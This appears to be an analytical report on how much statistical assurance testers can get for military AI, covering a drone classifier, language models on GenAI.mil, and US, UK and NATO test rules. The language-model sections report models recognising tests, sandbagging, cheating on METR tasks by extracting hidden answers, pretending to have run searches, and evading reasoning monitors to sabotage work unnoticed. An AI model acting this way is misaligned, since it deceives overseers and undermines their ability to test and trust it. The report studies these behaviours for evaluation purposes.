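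Developers have to build this approach into the design, because testers cannot divide a finished network into meaningful stages. Developers may resist it, since a single large network is often easier to optimise. Porter and colleagues observe that systems whose every step has a readable meaning typically perform worse on specific tasks. They therefore discuss designs that keep neural networks inside the modules.

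### Pooling the drone's results

A partial decision model can reduce the number of conditions that need separate trials. Suppose model induction suggests that terrain affects the drone's labels only through the contrast between vehicle and ground, and that the ten terrains fall into three bands of contrast, with 100 of the 300 clean trials in each. Testers could then pool results within each band:

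| What testers have established | Groups tested separately | Ceiling per group from 300 clean trials | Cost of a 1% ceiling in every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about terrain | 10 | 9.5% | $59.8 million |
| Terrain matters only through contrast | 3 | 3.0% | $17.9 million |
| Terrain does not matter | 1 | 1.0% | $6.0 million |

Before pooling, testers have to check the partial model. They could choose 3,000 recorded pictures of vehicles at random from the band that includes snow, replace the ground in each with snow, and count how often the drone's label changes. They don't need to know what the vehicles were, because they only compare the drone's labels before and after the change.

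If a vehicle has the wrong label in snow, either it already had the wrong label on its original ground or the move changed the label. The error rate in snow is therefore at most the rate for the whole band plus the chance that the move changes a label, provided the same mix of vehicles appears in snow. If no label changes in 3,000 pictures, the error rate in snow is at most about 3.2%, with 95% confidence overall. The 30 live trials in snow support only an upper limit of 9.5% by themselves.

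The 3.2% figure depends on edited snow affecting the drone as real snow does, but real snow also covers parts of the vehicle and changes the light. Shaya's results show how badly such an assumption can fail. A tester who pooled scenes because most of the background was hidden from the network would have expected about 95% accuracy in places where it was 31%.

If the drone mislabelled 10% of vehicles in snow, it would have a 96% chance of making at least one mistake in the 30 live trials there, so the trials would almost certainly reveal a collapse like the radar network's. They could easily miss an error rate of 4%. The assurance statement should therefore give 3.2% as a conditional figure, state the assumption about edited snow, and report 9.5% as the upper limit that the live trials support without that assumption.

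### When the developer will not tell

The programmes that refused to share their designs or allow instrumentation blocked both ways of recovering a model. Porter and colleagues recommend that the government obtain rights to a system's decision-making and learning processes and to the data it generates. They acknowledge that granting these rights is against developers' self-interest and that the Department of Defense has failed to secure them in the past.

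The vendor's reluctance is understandable, because the algorithm may be most of what it has to sell, and anyone who can record enough inputs and outputs can use them to train an imitation. Porter and colleagues list reuse across systems as a benefit of government ownership, but a vendor may lose the next contract because of it.

Most tests need less than ownership, so a contract could specify access according to what testers intend to do:

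| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Unlimited queries, with all outputs recorded | Covering parts of pictures, changing backgrounds, searching for failures |
| Records of what each module passes to the next | Testing modules alone and in chains, locating faults |
| Training data | Looking for shortcuts such as informative backgrounds |
| Permission to read and change internal values | Testing known mechanisms, as Huang and colleagues did |

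The first row would be enough for the drone's background test. A vendor worried about copying could host the queries on its own computers under a confidentiality agreement, as long as testers could confirm that the software matched the drone's. For records from real missions, Porter and colleagues recommend building data recording into the system. Sparrow and colleagues warn that space, weight and power sometimes limit instruments, which could be a problem on a small drone.

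A programme office should settle these terms before it chooses a supplier, while vendors are still competing. Tate and Sparrow's warning that a vendor may treat instruments as an attempt to take intellectual property outside the contract applies mainly to requests made later. (What Pentagon policy obliges vendors to provide is a separate matter.)

The office should also allow for the chance that access produces no usable model. In the table of pooled results, knowing that only contrast matters saves about $42 million. If the office thinks there is a one in four chance that access will establish this, access is worth at most about $10 million, minus the cost of the analysis.

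The rights have to cover updates as well, because retraining can change how a system treats vehicles that are not in the new data. Shaya compared networks trained with no images from a certain angle with networks that had such images for most vehicles but not all. The test angle was 45 degrees from the nearest angle in the remaining vehicles' own training images. On those vehicles, the first networks were 22.4% accurate and the second networks were 9.0% accurate. The second networks assigned most of the images to vehicles they had seen from that angle. A decision model recovered before such an update could therefore mislead testers about vehicles that the developer had not meant to affect.

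## What changes when the system is a general-purpose language model?

The reconnaissance drone has one job, so its testers can describe the tasks it will face. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, will attempt almost anything a user can put into words. Armed forces now use these models on a large scale. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has gained more than 1.7 million users since December 2025, out of a workforce of more than 3 million. In August 2026 it added military versions of ChatGPT and its rival Grok for unclassified work. The platform also supports more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

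Some military use of language models is closer to combat. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) describes deals to put models on classified networks, partly to support decisions in complex operations. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model on those networks. The Romanian daily Adevărul, in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, cites an Al Jazeera report that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

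The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was poised to move all classified work to other models within weeks. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

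### What testers can see

Testers who reach a model only through a vendor's interface can send it text and read its replies, but they cannot see the training data or the network's internal values. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) notes that outside researchers also cannot normally see the full reasoning that many models write before they answer. Pentagon test policy excludes generative AI, so it gives testers little help in asking vendors for more access.

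Testers can use random sampling without seeing inside the model, and a prompt costs far less than a $20,000 flight. Most of the cost is in checking the answers. If an officer needs five minutes to check each one, 299 answers take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250. Testers can therefore run many more trials than the drone's testers could, but the assumptions behind the zero-failure rule are harder to satisfy.

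### Three hundred prompts worth fifty-five

Suppose a headquarters uses a model to summarise patrol reports, and testers count a summary as a failure if it omits or invents an enemy position. They write 30 report templates and fill in each one ten times with different names, places and times. The model summarises all 300 reports correctly. If the results were independent, the testers could be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 1%.

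Reports from one template share a layout, a length and most of their wording, so a model that copes with one will probably cope with the other nine. Statisticians measure this likeness by a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two results from the same template are no more alike than two from different templates, and 1 if all ten results always agree. With m prompts per template, n prompts are worth roughly this many independent trials:

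n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 prompts are then worth about 55 independent trials, and the ceiling rises to about 5.3%. Writing more templates helps much more than filling in the same ones again:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Independent trials they are worth | Ceiling after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 | 5.3% |
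| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

At this correlation, 30 templates can never be worth more than 60 trials, however many prompts testers make from them.

Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run, because it contains no failures to compare. They could estimate it from smaller faults, such as misspelt names, or from an older model that fails more often. The formula also relies on a pessimistic assumption about how failures cluster. In a common statistical model that gives each template its own failure rate, the same clean run would support a ceiling of about 3.4%, still more than three times the ceiling for independent prompts.

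The templates also have to resemble the reports the headquarters will receive, some of which an enemy can write. If staff feed intercepted messages to a model, the enemy can plant instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest model resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an enemy who sent 300 such messages would have a 47% chance of at least one succeeding.

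### Which version did they test?

A vendor can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's system card compares the new model with the latest versions of its older models, and cautions that the older models' scores may differ from those published at launch. Vendors can also change the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations and found that the typical rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. They caution that changes to those instructions, among other adjustments, complicate the comparison, but any change in behaviour matters to a headquarters, whatever caused it.

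Updates also played a part in the Anthropic dispute, in which a federal appeals court upheld one of the government's supply chain risk designations of the company in September 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

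Even if the vendor acts in good faith, testers have to restart the count of trials after each update, as with the drone. A contract can require the vendor to keep a numbered version in service and announce every change. Testers can rerun a fixed set of prompts each day. A marked shift in the answers would reveal an unannounced change, but stable answers would not prove that the model was the same.

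Replacing one vendor's model with another's is a much larger change, and trials of the old model support no claim about the new one. If the Pentagon retested 100,000 custom agents with 299 prompts each, the checking would take about 2.5 million hours, or roughly 1,250 working years. The Pentagon would therefore have to decide which agents matter enough to test.

### When the model recognises a test

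Language models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model questions such as whether a user or a grader would receive the answer. Each model's score is the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

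These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks. Other studies look for unprompted remarks in a model's reasoning. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI published tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. Williams and colleagues later ran those tests on GPT-5.2, together with tests for cheating, and compared the results with ordinary ChatGPT conversations:

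| Sign of recognition | Scheming and cheating tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that it is in a test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% |

When the researchers directly asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, the copies correctly identified at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests, including ordinary coding and mathematics tests. They also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Li and colleagues cite similar findings from 2025. Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it recognised a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Testers should not rely on a single measure of recognition, because *Evaluation Awareness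 Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that six ways of measuring it in open models barely agreed.

The zero-failure rule assumes a system is as likely to fail in a trial as in use. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test, so only the trials it does not detect count as evidence. If it detects 80% of 300 independent test prompts, the other 60 support a ceiling of 4.9% on its failure probability in use. If it detects 99%, only three remain and the ceiling rises to 63%.

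Nobody has shown that current models are this consistent. A model's ability to recognise a test also matters more for conduct it could adjust, such as exceeding its permissions, than for honest mistakes, since a model that misreads map references will probably misread them in a test too. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, so that testers underestimate what it can do.

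*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between signs of a test that come from the task and signs that come from the test environment. A request to help plan a strike may look like a test because models rarely receive such requests, but it would look the same in a war, so a trial that includes it could still represent real use. A suspiciously tidy file system would appear only in the trial, and testers should fix it. In military use, there is also a risk that a model mistakes a real operation for an exercise. This could be dangerous because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may behave badly if it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

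### Testing on real conversations

Building tests from real use can make them less recognisable. Williams and colleagues took conversations with one model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the next model answer that message before the new model's release. All three signs of recognition then appeared at rates within 2.6 times those in real conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a second developer, reports that its model mentioned being in a test about as often during tests as in normal use, except in tests that deliberately tried to get round its safeguards.

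The method also predicts how often a new model will misbehave. Most forecasts for three GPT-5 models came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

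The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated service and the real one, and OpenAI says it has since fixed the most likely cause. A ministry could apply the method to its own logs, inside its own network. The resulting operational profile for paperwork would be far better than one built from templates, but the ministry has no logs from which to build a profile for a future war.

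### How METR reported a result it did not trust

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, faced a scoring problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, one for each way of treating the cheating:

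| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and says that 270 hours is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

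METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. It said it based this judgment on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress, so readers can see that the conclusion does not rest on the three estimates. One weakness is that OpenAI supplied the other scores.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI had given it the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards, and had to approve the report before publication. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions. But because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

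Military testers could report their results in the same way. Suppose the headquarters' model finds an answer key for 30 of 300 independent reports and summarises the other 270 correctly without one. The ceiling on its failure probability is 13.3% if testers count the 30 as failures, 1.1% if they discard them, and 1.0% if they count them as successes. An official who saw only the 1.0% figure would not know that it counts 30 cases of cheating as successes.

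### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users sent one request a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests would happen almost twice a day. To rule out such a rate by random sampling, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from much smaller samples. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They estimate p for every prompt in a test set, take the ten highest values, and convert each to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

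log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one prompt in n meets or exceeds, and a and b are constants fitted to the ten values. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10³ chance. The tenfold rise in n cuts the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the straight line, each further tenfold rise cuts the remaining exponent by a quarter, to 2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 for one in 100,000. A service that handles 100,000 prompts should therefore expect to receive one with about a 2% chance of producing a failure.

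Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also accurately forecast how often models answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as seeking power, though they caution that a model may behave differently in open-ended work.

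The experiments never extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, and the method relies on the test prompts and later prompts being of the same kind. An enemy who adapts to the model breaks that assumption. The method also requires estimates of very small probabilities, and measuring a chance of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of answers to one prompt. Most of the experiments avoided this by using the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful sentence, which testers can get only through an interface that reveals it. The forecasts come without a confidence level, so testers can use them to decide where to look for failures but should report them separately from any ceiling on the failure rate.

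### Written reasoning as evidence

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, can provide a rough decision model. Suppose the headquarters' model recommends a northern route and gives as its reason that the southern bridge is down. Testers can edit the report in the prompt to say that the bridge is intact, then run the prompt again. If the recommendation changes in this and many similar cases, the reasoning helps to predict what the model will do. If the model still recommends the northern route, its stated reason did not determine the recommendation.

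A model's written reasoning can also reveal misconduct that doesn't show in its answer, such as a plan to cheat. But a model may still be misbehaving even if it writes nothing suspicious. Li and colleagues treat how often models say they recognise a test as a lower bound on how often they do, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that a model's written reasoning had become less reliable as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new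 Astra model*, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, but says developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra's behaviour may well have improved, but its misconduct could also have become harder to spot. METR had raised this possibility in June, when it took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

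Testers should therefore count reasoning that describes cheating as evidence of a fault, but should not lower the ceiling because the reasoning looks clean. They also need to recheck how well reasoning predicts behaviour in each new model. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same network layers several times. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

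## What do defence ministries require, and can their testers deliver it?

A law dating from 1983 requires the Pentagon's director of operational testing to give an opinion on whether the testing of each major weapon was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law sets no numerical threshold for either judgement. If the director called the reconnaissance drone effective and its 300 error-free trials adequate, a reader still would not know whether the trials had ruled out error rates above 1% or only those above 10%.

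Directive 3000.09 (2023), the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also requires testers to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, but "minimise" sets no numerical limit either. Random trials cannot show that a weapon meets the requirement about adversaries, because a ceiling on the average failure probability holds only while the enemy does not change the operational profile.

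### The rules of December 2024

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) governs operational testing in general, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, as they would for the drone. It excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward) and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. The headquarters' language model would therefore fall outside the manual, though the instruction would still apply if the department bought the model through its normal acquisition system. Despite excluding generative AI, the manual tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

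The manual's rules on data are among its most useful for testing a black box. Developers and testers may share one test dataset, but testers must also keep an independent one that developers never see and that has no examples in common with the others. This stops a vendor from tuning the drone to the test. Results on the independent set do not automatically give a ceiling on the average failure probability, because the set is meant both to represent operations and to contain unfamiliar examples that test robustness. To get one, testers would have to reweight the results to match the operational profile or draw a separate random sample.

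Testers must also define criteria for an adequate test, and the manual gives two examples. One measures how similar the test data are to the training data. The other compares the combinations of features in a dataset with those in the operational environment, much as Cody and colleagues did with their digits. Both measures describe the data, so a good score on either puts no limit on the failure probability. The manual sets no pass mark for them and doesn't specify whether test data should resemble the training data more or less. Very similar pictures would make the drone seem more reliable than it is, while very different ones might show conditions it will never meet.

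In an assessment called the risk-based level of test, analysts judge how much independent testing a decision needs, given the acquisition strategy and the data already available, and they update it over the system's life. A companion assessment covers what could go wrong on the missions of the unit that uses the system. Analysts can estimate a new truck's risk from earlier trucks, but for a black box the reasoning is partly circular, because they need the probability of failure to decide how much to test and need the tests to learn that probability. They can still rank systems by the harm a failure would do. A drone that helps decide where a patrol looks needs less testing than one that decides where a missile lands, even if both have the same error rate.

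The manual requires programme managers to ensure that test agencies get the training data and the model's technical specifications, and to make trained models and the associated data rights available to the test team. Test organisations must work with programme managers on contract terms that cover the model's architecture, its trained parameters and the training method. In principle, these rules address the complaint by Porter and colleagues that programmes kept their designs from testers. But a programme manager can only pass on what the contract obtained, and the rules do not add data rights to contracts already signed without them.

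The hardest requirement is that testers define the operational space, collect evidence and develop a "rationale for system performance across the full space". For an aircraft, testers can base that rationale on aerodynamics. The office of the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, USD(R&E), considers comprehensive testing of a large space feasible only when testers can describe how performance varies across it, so that they can interpolate and extrapolate. It adds that this is difficult for machine learning, which lacks an underlying theory, and recommends repeated testing that continues after fielding. The manual, which comes from another Pentagon office, therefore requires a kind of argument that USD(R&E) has called difficult to make. Testers of the drone could offer a weaker version, with an upper limit on the average error rate and a list of conditions about which they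 can claim nothing. It is unclear from the manual whether that would meet the requirement.

Under the manual, testers should also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. This resembles simulatability, which researchers use to judge explanations. If soldiers who have flown the drone for a month can predict which vehicles it will mislabel, they have a working model of its decisions, even if no engineer has written one down, and testers could measure how good that model is.

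None of these requirements appears to have changed since 2024. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, still listed the AI manual without amendments in its *DoW Manuals & Publications* in July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no amendment to the general instruction in its entries up to April 2026. Changes are likely, because the director's office (DOT&E) announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it will "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

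### What a test report must contain

Neither the manual nor the instruction's list of report contents requires an upper bound on the failure probability. The table below takes the items of the model assurance statement for the drone and sets the nearest requirement beside each:

| Item in the statement | Nearest requirement in the 2024 rules |
|---|---|
| Property claimed | Metrics such as accuracy, in the test strategy |
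| Conditions covered | Test conditions, in the report |
| Bound and confidence level | A "predetermined level of confidence", in a glossary definition |
| Assumptions | No separate entry |
| Not tested | Test limitations, in the plan and the report |
| Trials and money spent | Data, in the report; cost, in the test strategy |
| Price of the next step up | None |
| Void if | Criteria for retesting, in the plan for sustaining the system |

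The phrase about confidence comes from the definition of "scientific rigor", which the instruction requires throughout. It does not set a confidence level or specify what testers must be confident of, though a strict reader could argue that a confidence level means nothing without a bound or an interval. The instruction also requires testers to quantify risks only "where possible", so a team with few trials can easily decide that it was not possible.

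The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a specific dataset. Like the contractor's "100% success", that percentage does not show how many trials were run, so a high score may be based on only a few.

The strategy, which the programme manager and the test team agree on before testing, covers cost, but the report is not required to. An official who reads only the report therefore sees the limitations without what it would cost to remove them. Test plans come closer to an honest assessment, because under the instruction they must include a projection of how each limitation will affect the evaluation. For the drone, a careful planner could write that the trials may include no vehicles under netting, in which case the error rate for those vehicles could be anything up to 100%.

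Testers may add the missing items. The instruction encourages Bayesian methods and sequential testing, which produce the kind of figures an assurance statement needs. DOT&E must approve the test plans for every system on its oversight list before operational testing starts. At that point it could ask for a bound and an estimate of what the next step would require, without waiting for Congress to change the law.

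### Britain and NATO

Britain's JSP 936 (2024), the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, implements the ethical principles the ministry published in 2022. One requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and another requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs. The principles set no failure probability or confidence level.

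The British approach differs mainly in its heavy reliance on safety cases, which project teams write for their own systems, while the American law requires an outside official to give a verdict on a test. A safety case has an obvious place to record assumptions and doubts, but an outside verdict gives more protection against a team that wants its own system approved, which was the weakness that the *Nimrod Review* exposed.

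NATO's members agreed in 2021 that AI applications should have explicit, well-defined use cases, and that testing and assurance should cover safety, security and robustness within those use cases over the whole life cycle. This demands less than a rationale for the full operational space, so testers of a black box have a better chance of meeting it. But defining a use case helps only if commanders keep to it. NATO also leaves certification to existing alliance and national procedures, so members may call a system "reliable" on the basis of different evidence.

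### How the test office reports missing evidence

At the end of September 2025, DOT&E had 173 systems on its list for operational or live-fire testing. It published 28 evaluations of individual systems in the 2025 fiscal year. In ten of them it could not fully assess whether the system was effective, whether troops could keep it working in the field, or whether it would survive attack, because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data.

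A shortage of evidence is an old problem in weapons testing. In 26 evaluations, the office found testing adequate in 16, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four, which is similar to the pattern of the previous nine years. Its reasons for the lower ratings included tests not done before early fielding, test systems that differed from the ones troops would receive, poor simulation, too little data for rigorous analysis, and ranges that could not reproduce realistic conditions.

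DOT&E could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. The sample is so small that the drop could be due to chance. If the rate were still 53%, four or fewer of 11 systems would be found effective about 21% of the time.

Three entries in the annual report show the wording DOT&E uses when it lacks evidence. DOT&E does not describe any of the three systems as AI, but testers of AI would have to make the same choice of words.

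The first concerns the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of linked systems for military cyber operations. Nobody tested the whole architecture in fiscal year 2025. DOT&E wrote that "insufficient data have been collected to enable a preliminary assessment" of its effectiveness and suitability. It recommended regular tests but did not say how badly the architecture might perform.

The entry on the army's long-range hypersonic missile, Dark Eagle, is more informative. The office again reports insufficient data, but adds that it does not expect to have enough for a full evaluation until operational tests finish in early 2027. It also warns that until the navy, which shares the missile, has measured its destructive effect, planners may fire more missiles than they need or fail to achieve their aim.

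The entry on a new air-defence radar, LTAMDS, comes closest to a usable assurance statement. The army tested three prototypes between July and December 2024. DOT&E judged the radar "not currently suitable", partly because of low reliability. It also concluded that the tests gave some insight into the radar's performance against air-breathing threats, such as aircraft and cruise missiles, but none into its performance against tactical ballistic missiles, because the accreditation of the simulation was not valid. A commander can therefore see which threats the evidence covers and why it doesn't cover the others. If the drone's testers had no valid simulation of netting, they could similarly report that they had evidence for vehicles in the open but none for vehicles under netting.

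None of the three published entries gives a bound. The detailed findings on the radar are classified, so cleared readers may have figures that the public does not. In the public versions, "insufficient data" can mean anything from no trials to a few trials short of the target. The difference matters to an official because with no trials the failure probability could be as high as 100%, while 200 random trials without a failure would support a ceiling of 1.5%.

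### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the director's office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work there. The list has 173 systems, nearly four for each remaining member of staff, including managers.

The effects of the restructuring appeared within weeks. In June 2025 a joint test agency began the main operational test of software that medics use to record the treatment of patients in war zones. DOT&E commented on early drafts of the test plan but did not approve the final version or observe the test, which it attributed to staff constraints after the restructuring. The general instruction requires DOT&E to approve the plan before such a test begins, so the test broke the rule unless it had an exception. In August DOT&E also missed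 a cyber assessment of the department's own office software because it was short of staff.

The office also shortened its oversight list. In July 2025 it dropped a chemical-agent detector on the grounds that development had stabilised, although the manufacturer's upgrades still needed retesting before anyone could evaluate the detector accurately. That month it also dropped a vehicle navigation system whose follow-on test was not due until 2026. Removing stable programmes is reasonable when staff are few, but each round of retraining puts a learned system's stability in doubt.

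It is too early to measure how the cuts have affected test quality. About the same share of tests were adequate in the 2025 fiscal year as in earlier years, but the cuts came eight months into that year. DOT&E plans to study the department's test workforce to find out what gaps in expertise the recent reductions have left. It already reports a need for people skilled in software integration and data analysis, to collect enough data to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. People with these skills would check whether the drone's trials were independent or whether the profile matched the area of use.

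More staff in the director's office would solve only part of the problem, because the armed services' own agencies run most of the tests. On the cyber architecture, DOT&E found that these agencies could not keep up with the constantly changing software, and that the services kept fielding new capabilities without enough testing.

Testers are also short of equipment. According to DOT&E, test ranges need updatable stand-ins for unmanned systems, and safe areas where several such systems can operate together. Rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, high-fidelity models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two validated threat models for operational tests.

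### Fielding sooner on thinner evidence

DOT&E itself now argues for rapid fielding, which it describes as a top priority for the Secretary. It wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Testers would collect realistic data earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. They would also use data from early versions already in service.

The office's own record supports part of this argument, since two of its reports came too late to guide the first decisions to field the systems they covered. In November 2023 it tested a tool that shows commanders the state of their medical units, and it published the results in May 2025. By then the developers had made several improvements. If a vendor retrained the drone monthly, a report that took as long would describe a version 18 updates old. The office also tested billing software for military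 hospitals in the 2023 fiscal year. It reported in February 2025 that the software was not effective for the full billing process, almost a year after the department had finished installing the wider health-records system at its major hospitals.

In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since an uncrewed vehicle poses a different risk to human life from a crewed one. It still expected financial and operational risks from large systems. This is an argument for gathering evidence faster. If looser range rules let the drone's team fly eight trials a day instead of four, 299 trials would take about 37 days instead of 75, with no loss of assurance. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, come closer to accepting less evidence. They hold that the amount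 of testing an AI-enabled system needs depends on its context, including how urgently troops need the system.

Merging the phases of testing creates a statistical problem. Developmental testers choose conditions to learn about the design, so their results are not a random sample of the conditions the system will meet in use, and many come from versions that engineers have since changed. The instruction requires a formal process for deciding which earlier data are still valid, including a check on whether later hardware or software changes have affected them. Testers will struggle to show that the data are still valid for a system whose decision-making cannot be modelled, because nobody can say which behaviours a change has not affected.

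Early fielding can also give soldiers faulty weapons. The US Army began issuing its new squad weapons in March 2024 and completed an operational assessment that October. DOT&E reports that most of the automatic rifles fitted with the new computerised sight did not stay aligned with it, and that soldiers described ill effects from the weapons' gas. Supporters of early fielding could fairly reply that the army found the misalignment before it had equipped every unit, since a soldier notices that fault on the firing range. The drone's errors would be harder to notice, because a wrong label looks the same as a right one.

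The strongest objection to thin evidence is that nobody can sensibly accept a risk without knowing its size. Suppose the drone's team flies four trials a day. Stopping after 59 clean trials instead of 299 saves 60 days and $4.8 million, but raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to 5%. If the drone would replace human observers who mislabel 8% of vehicles, an official has good reason to field it after 59 trials. If the observers mislabel only 2%, the drone's error rate could be more than twice theirs, and the official may prefer to wait. Urgency may justify either choice, but the official needs to know the 5% bound to decide.

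Supplying that figure adds little delay, because the calculation takes minutes once the trials are over and works for any number of trials. Much of the disagreement over speed and evidence is about how many trials to run, and an official who favours very few can still insist that testers state what the results support.

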